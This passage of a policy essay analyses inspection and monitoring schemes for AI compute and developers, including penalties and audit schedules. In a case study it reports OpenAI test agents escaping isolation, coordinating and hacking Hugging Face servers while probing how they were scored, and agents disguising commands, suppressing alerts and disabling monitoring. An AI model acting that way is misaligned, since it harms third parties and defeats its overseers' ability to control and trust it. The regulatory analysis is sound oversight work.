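An agreement can reduce these costs by limiting the number of sites. The draft treaty forbids countries from spreading their chips over too many places to monitor, and the technical body can order them to use fewer. With 25 sites instead of 100, inspectors could visit each site four times as often without making more visits in total. But the sites would also be larger and could finish a forbidden run sooner, so without good records much of the saving would disappear.

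A violator could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider this a serious problem because sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. But dividing the run also exposes the violator to more inspections. If the detection probability is 0.2 at each site and visits are independent, a run spread over four sites has a 59 percent chance of detection. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) finds the same effect for nuclear warheads hidden on satellites, where even a small random sample becomes likely to find a warhead as the number of warheads grows.

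Visits to declared sites do not reveal undeclared ones, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch knew which companies owned 15.7 million of the chips, but not where most of those were housed. It looked only for large facilities, so a determined government could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

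Random visits are a poor way to search for hidden sites. Suppose a country has 200 suspicious buildings and one of them contains a secret cluster all year. If inspectors use all 20 challenge inspections on different buildings and *β* is 0.3, they find the cluster with probability 0.07. If informants and electricity data narrow the list to 40 buildings, the probability rises to 0.35. Spending on intelligence would therefore probably help more to find hidden sites than a larger inspection quota.

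Visits to declared sites may still provide indirect evidence of secret ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a violator that does its forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses a large monitored one for the final training. If inspectors at the declared site find an unfamiliar training method, they have reason to ask where its developers tested it. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes raise a similar question when uranium traces do not match a state's declaration.

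### Continuous monitoring

Once a site needs hundreds of visits a year, it makes more sense to install permanent monitoring equipment. The draft treaty lists cameras, devices on the chips, and sensors that measure power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also ask operators to declare every job, and check the declarations by rerunning some of the jobs elsewhere. If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off, and the technical body verifies that they stay off.

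The main advantage of continuous monitoring is that it leaves no gap in which to hide even a short run. It can also raise an alarm in time to stop the run. Baker and colleagues add that devices outside the chips could be attached to existing hardware, whereas some chips without adequate security features may need replacing. Remote monitoring also saves travel, although someone still has to install the equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

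However, even continuous monitoring may not reveal what a site is computing. Power meters show that chips are busy, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software trained on measurements from a supercomputer identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But those jobs came from users with no reason to disguise them, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion. Even a 5 percent error rate would make false alarms a problem at a site that runs thousands of honest jobs a year.

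Let *m* be the probability that continuous monitoring misses a violation. If visits are independent of it, the total detection probability is

*P* = 1 − *m* · exp(−*λT*(1 − *β*)).

Suppose *m* is 0.5 and evidence lasts three months. Monitoring alone then deters a violator with a penalty ratio of 1. The inspector still needs 9.2 visits a year to reach a detection probability of 0.9, compared with 13 without monitoring. Monitoring saves the most visits when the penalty is heavy, as the IAEA's satellite images do.

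Limiting what the chips can do can improve *m* by leaving the monitor less to interpret. With current methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in small groups, for example of 128, with only a slow link to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then mostly check cables, which is easier than interpreting computations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose chips that stop working after a set number of operations.

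Governments and companies will probably object most strongly on grounds of secrecy. A device that can identify which model a chip is training might also be able to copy it, and militaries may refuse to allow such devices at their sites at all. The draft treaty offers sensitive sites more automated methods and less access for foreign inspectors. That may be necessary to get an agreement, but inspectors would then depend most on unproven technology at the sites where a government could most easily hide a violation.

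So far, the most progress has been on monitoring where chips are. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide system would cost under $1 million to develop and that its servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. Location verification would not show whether a chip in the right building is taking part in a forbidden run.

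### Resident evaluators

The alternative is to station people at the site. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed resident evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Some domestic regulators already do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present.

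The draft treaty would also use resident inspectors. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved it in writing. The United States and China would also place auditors inside some high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories whose new work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

A resident inspector needs no visa or flight to check a site, so the operator gets no warning. Someone who works there every day also learns what normal activity looks like and which employees to ask about an odd result. A team visiting for two days may spend much of the first day finding its way around. Residents can also discuss a discrepancy with the staff before anyone makes an accusation, so a false alarm does less harm.

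Residents also take fewer inspector-days than frequent visits. Two residents working 200 days each use 400 inspector-days a year, the same as 33 visits by the traveling team of three. If evidence lasts three months, 33 visits already give a detection probability above 0.99, so residents would be wasteful. If evidence lasts two weeks, 33 visits give a probability of only 0.59, and an inspectorate that needs a higher one would do better to post residents. Visits are not a realistic way to detect a 28-hour run that leaves no records.

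But two residents are not enough for a run that short either. If they work the same 40-hour week, nobody is watching about three quarters of the time, including the whole weekend. An inspectorate would need five or six people per site, or about 550 for 100 sites, to have one person present around the clock. Residents with normal working hours therefore still need cameras or records that show what the chips did overnight and on weekends.

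A resident inspector may also become too close to the host, as the private auditors in Gujarat were to the plants that paid them. Evaluators at an AI company might hope for a job there or come to trust the staff they see every day. An agreement can counter this by paying residents from a source other than the company, moving them every year or two, and forbidding the company to hire them afterwards. The draft's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run also helps, since they answer to rival governments.

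What residents see depends on where they work. Evaluators in a company's offices can study its models and plans, but the company may train on chips it rents in another country. Inspectors in a data center can see which machines are busy but may not know why. An agreement that limits training would probably need both groups, and they would have to share findings without revealing either host's secrets.

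Resident inspectors and random visits also work well together. If residents miss a violation with probability 0.3, evidence of a violation lasts three months, and a separate team adds 1.3 random visits a year, the detection probability rises from 0.70 to 0.76. The gain is small, but the visits also protect against residents who have stopped looking. If the residents at one site miss everything, the visiting team still detects a violation with probability 0.2, which is enough to deter an operator with a penalty ratio of 4.

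## Where the models fail to describe AI developers

The visit rates for AI compute sites depend on penalty ratios that nobody has measured. For companies, part of the ratio is now public because laws in Europe and the United States cap fines.

### Fines and a five-billion-dollar gain

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

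For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $0.6 billion. Suppose that it could gain $5 billion by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a model several months before its competitors. This gain is an assumption, not an estimate for any real company. If detection costs the company both the gain and the maximum fine, the deterrence threshold is

5/(0.6 + 5) = 0.89.

If the company can pay the fine and keep the gain, no probability of detection is high enough to deter it, since it would be left with $4.4 billion even if it were sure to be fined.

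The actual fine might also be much lower. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce, cancel or increase the fine. With a fine of $0.2 billion, the threshold rises to 0.96.

Detection may cost a company more than the fine, so the next table adds other assumed losses to the maximum fine. It counts lost sales in full, which overstates the penalty because a company that sells less also has lower costs.

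| Consequences of detection | Total loss | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine only | $0.6 billion | 0.89 |
| Fine and $2 billion of damage to reputation | $2.6 billion | 0.66 |
| Fine and a year without access to a quarter of its market | $5.6 billion | 0.47 |
| Fine and a year without a license to sell anything | $20.6 billion | 0.20 |

The fine works much better against small violations. If skipping a safety test saves the company $50 million, a detection probability of 0.08 is enough to deter it.

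American fines are far smaller. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large AI developer pays at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. At a detection probability of 0.5, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth $1 million or less. The act also requires developers to file an annual disclosure statement, which is a little like a license, but operating without one costs only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

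The fine also depends on whether one official decides to bring a case. In Illinois, New York and California, only the state's attorney general can seek these civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### An audit once a year

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follows it.

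A company that hires its own auditor knows when the audit will take place, so it can plan a short violation for the months in between. American counties similarly had cleaner air on days when they knew the monitors would be running. But an air filter collects particles on a single day, while an auditor can read documents from the whole year. A scheduled audit can therefore still find

- a released model for which the company never did the risk assessment it had promised
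- internal records of a serious incident that it did not report
- public summaries that contradict the full documents
- managers who are responsible for safety on paper but have no power to stop a project.

An inspection will probably miss a training run that left no record. The act requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for training logs.

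The gain could also exceed the fines well before the next annual audit. If the assumed $5 billion builds up evenly over a year, the company gains as much as the first Illinois fine in under two hours, and as much as the maximum EU fine in 44 days. A violation that starts just after an audit can continue for twelve months before the next one. Auditors would have to make eight more visits a year, evenly spaced, to keep the time between visits below 44 days.

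The auditor's independence affects *β*. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform there, and an auditor may hope for next year's contract. For security reasons, the developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

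Between audits, detection depends mostly on people inside the company, who can report a violation at any time. The act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively easy to set up, but warn that their effect depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent when 20 people know and 23 percent when five know.

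### A breach that nobody ordered

In every inspection game, someone chooses to violate the rule. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

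OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as actions "that no human directed". METR, an organization that studies the behavior of AI models, concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the exercises were scored. Many of the agents involved had exercises with no solution. They had already worked out the answers that the scoring program expected, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the program would also check how they had found them. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

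A fine on OpenAI could only have worked by giving people at the company a reason to take more precautions, because the agents themselves would not have paid it. Staff had several chances to take them. One team noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the company had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

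The penalty therefore has to outweigh the cost of precautions rather than the gain from a violation. Let *q*₀ be the probability of an accident without a precaution, *q*₁ the probability with it, and *F* the penalty, which the company is sure to pay after an accident. The precaution is worthwhile for the company if it costs less than

(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*F*.

After the breach, OpenAI found that its agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it used the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT service. Suppose such a precaution cuts the yearly accident probability from an assumed 0.2 to 0.002. The company would spend up to $119 million on it if an accident led to the maximum EU fine of $600 million, but only up to $198,000 if it led to a $1 million fine from Illinois.

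Some precautions cost more than either amount. A two-week delay to a product that earns $5 billion a year costs about $190 million in revenue. If the company also had to pay for $1 billion of damage to others, the precaution would be worth up to $317 million, which is more than the delay costs. This is the usual argument for liability, which makes a company count harm to third parties as its own cost. OpenAI did pause some training after the breach, though no court had ordered it to.

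### Negligence instead of intent

Laws against hacking fit such accidents poorly. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* explains that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It suggests that negligence may fit better, because OpenAI deliberately tested models with hacking abilities and reduced safeguards in an environment that failed to contain them. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that a computer-crime law from 1990 may not cover the negligent release of a harmful system.

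The EU's fines cover negligence as well as intent. A court may not need to understand an AI model to find the company at fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law scholar Anat Lior compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where the circumstances alone may be enough to show fault.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). It wants $2,500 per violation (Engadget, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If the court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be about $200,000.

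The state's other demands matter much more. It wants a court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments, which would impose the precautions directly. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Without that, a company can pay a fine and keep its gain. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

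### Inspections for accidents

Random timing helps against people who plan around the inspector, but nobody plans an accident, and regular visits find accidents sooner on average. Suppose an accident is equally likely on any day and leaves lasting evidence. Visits every 30 days find it after an average of 15 days. Random visits at the same average rate take an average of 30 days, because more accidents happen during long gaps between visits than during short ones.

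Even regular monthly visits would have been much too slow for the Hugging Face breach. Agents found usable passwords on July 10 and had extensive access to the company's servers by July 12. Only automatic monitoring can stop something that fast. OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts tell staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes the response faster but means false alarms will interrupt more work.

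Ordinary accident models also have a weakness, because they describe machines that do not hide their faults, and AI agents may hide theirs. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit cites an October OpenAI report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious inspector might therefore assume, as Diamond did for machines, that the failure will come at the worst possible time.

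Intent matters again once the company knows about an accident, because it can then choose whether to report it. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Suppose that admitting an accident costs a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that concealing it costs the same plus a fine, but only if the accident is discovered. Reporting has the lower expected cost if the probability of discovery is above 100/(100 + *F*), where *F* is the fine in millions of dollars. This threshold is 0.99 at the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation and 0.14 at the EU maximum of $600 million.

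OpenAI could hardly have kept this breach secret, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An accident inside a company's own network is easier to hide. Outside investigators may also depend on the company's goodwill. METR's team worked at OpenAI by invitation for six days, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the team's report. The investigators admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

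### Gains that depend on rivals

Nuclear inspectors can use the same conversion times for decades, but an AI company's gain from a violation can change within months as competitors release new models. Suppose a regulator sets the detection probability at 0.5 for a company with a penalty ratio of 1. If the gain then doubles every six months and the penalty stays the same, the detection probability needed to deter a violation rises to 0.67 after six months and 0.80 after a year.

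The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which adds to the problem. If a company's turnover triples from $20 billion to $60 billion and its gain from a violation triples to $15 billion, the maximum fine is still $0.6 billion that year, so the threshold rises from 0.89 to 0.96.

Rules based on computation become outdated too. Ansari reports that the computation used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a company would take about 20 months to go from 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, to 10²⁶, the Illinois threshold.

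A company's gain from violating also depends on what its competitors do. For example, an undetected violation might be worth 2 to a company if its rival complies, and 6 if the rival violates, because complying would then also mean falling behind. If the company loses 4 when it is caught, the detection probability needed to deter it is 0.33 when the rival complies and 0.60 when the rival violates. At a detection probability of 0.5, each company does what it expects the other to do, so it complies as long as it thinks its rival is more likely to comply than to violate.

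Inspections can deter a company partly by showing it that its rivals comply. Models with a single inspected party omit this effect, which requires the results to be public. Illinois makes developers publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about countries, which may not limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same.

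If several companies break the same rule, punishing only one may shift its customers to the others. Anthropic and Meta, two of OpenAI's competitors, have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests. A regulator facing several violators has to act against all of them at once or explain why it chose one, and either may make a penalty less likely.

### Governments that protect their own companies

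In the simple inspection game, an undetected violation is worse for the inspector than a detected one. That may not be true of a government that wants its own companies to lead in AI. A secret violation could strengthen its industry, while exposing the violation could help foreign competitors. If the government loses no more from an undetected violation than from a detected one, its best choice is never to visit, because a visit costs money and brings no benefit. The company then violates the rule however large the official penalty is.

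There are signs of such a conflict of interest. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

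Governments may also judge foreign companies more harshly. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on the computer-security blog Schneier on Security, argues that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges.

But a country can have more than one inspector. California sued OpenAI, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and more than a dozen states asked it to preserve documents. An international inspectorate, however, depends on the national government alone to let its inspectors in. If the penalty for a violation would badly damage the country's leading AI company, the government may refuse access or, like North Korea, leave the treaty.

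### Breaches that a visitor cannot recognize

A forbidden training run can look just like a permitted one, so inspectors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on companies' own figures for how much computation they use, with no independent technical way to check those figures.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses the same number to improve it. Illinois counts both, and the total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is above its threshold. If the company presents the results as two unrelated models, each seems to be below the threshold. An auditor would have to discover that the second model started as a copy of the first.

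Other rules depend on judgment. Each company in Illinois writes its own plan for managing risks and can be fined for not following it, so vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones. The law also allows a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Two competent auditors could read the same document and disagree, and more visits would not resolve this because the document would be just as ambiguous.

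The volume of evidence is a further obstacle. Even with extensive access, METR's investigators could not simply read the transcripts they had from the Hugging Face incident, because there were about 1,300 and each was extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, although METR describes those agents as often unreliable.

A company may also follow a rule that does not make its models safe. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying a technical limit, such as a maximum number of operations, does not show whether the limit addresses the underlying danger. If it does not, inspectors could deter every violation without reducing the risk.

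### What rough payoffs can still decide

A defender of the models can reply that many decisions do not require exact payoffs. The next table varies the assumed gain for the earlier company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Assumed gain | Detection probability needed, fine only | Detection probability needed, fine and a year without sales |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| $5 billion | 0.89 | 0.20 |
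| $10 billion | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The gain varies by a factor of five across the rows, but the fine alone always requires a detection probability above three quarters, and the heavier penalty never requires more than one third. A legislator who doesn't know which row is right can still see that the fine is too small for violations of this size.

Inspectors can compare schedules without knowing what a violation is worth, because in Avenhaus and Krieger's models the same schedule detects violations soonest whatever their value. Suppose that Illinois added a second audit in the middle of each year. If an audit always finds a continuing violation, the longest a violation could last would fall from twelve months to six, whether the company gains $1 million a month or $1 billion. A sudden change in the market wouldn't alter that improvement, though six months might still be too long to deter the company.

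The choice between regular and random visits depends on the kind of violation the inspector expects, not on the violation's exact value. An AI company can have both accidents and deliberate violations, so continuous monitoring combined with a few unannounced inspections would suit it better than either alone. But to compare schedules, an inspector needs some idea of how likely each visit is to find a violation. That chance is close to zero for a breach that looks exactly like permitted work, so twenty visits a year are hardly more likely to find it than one.
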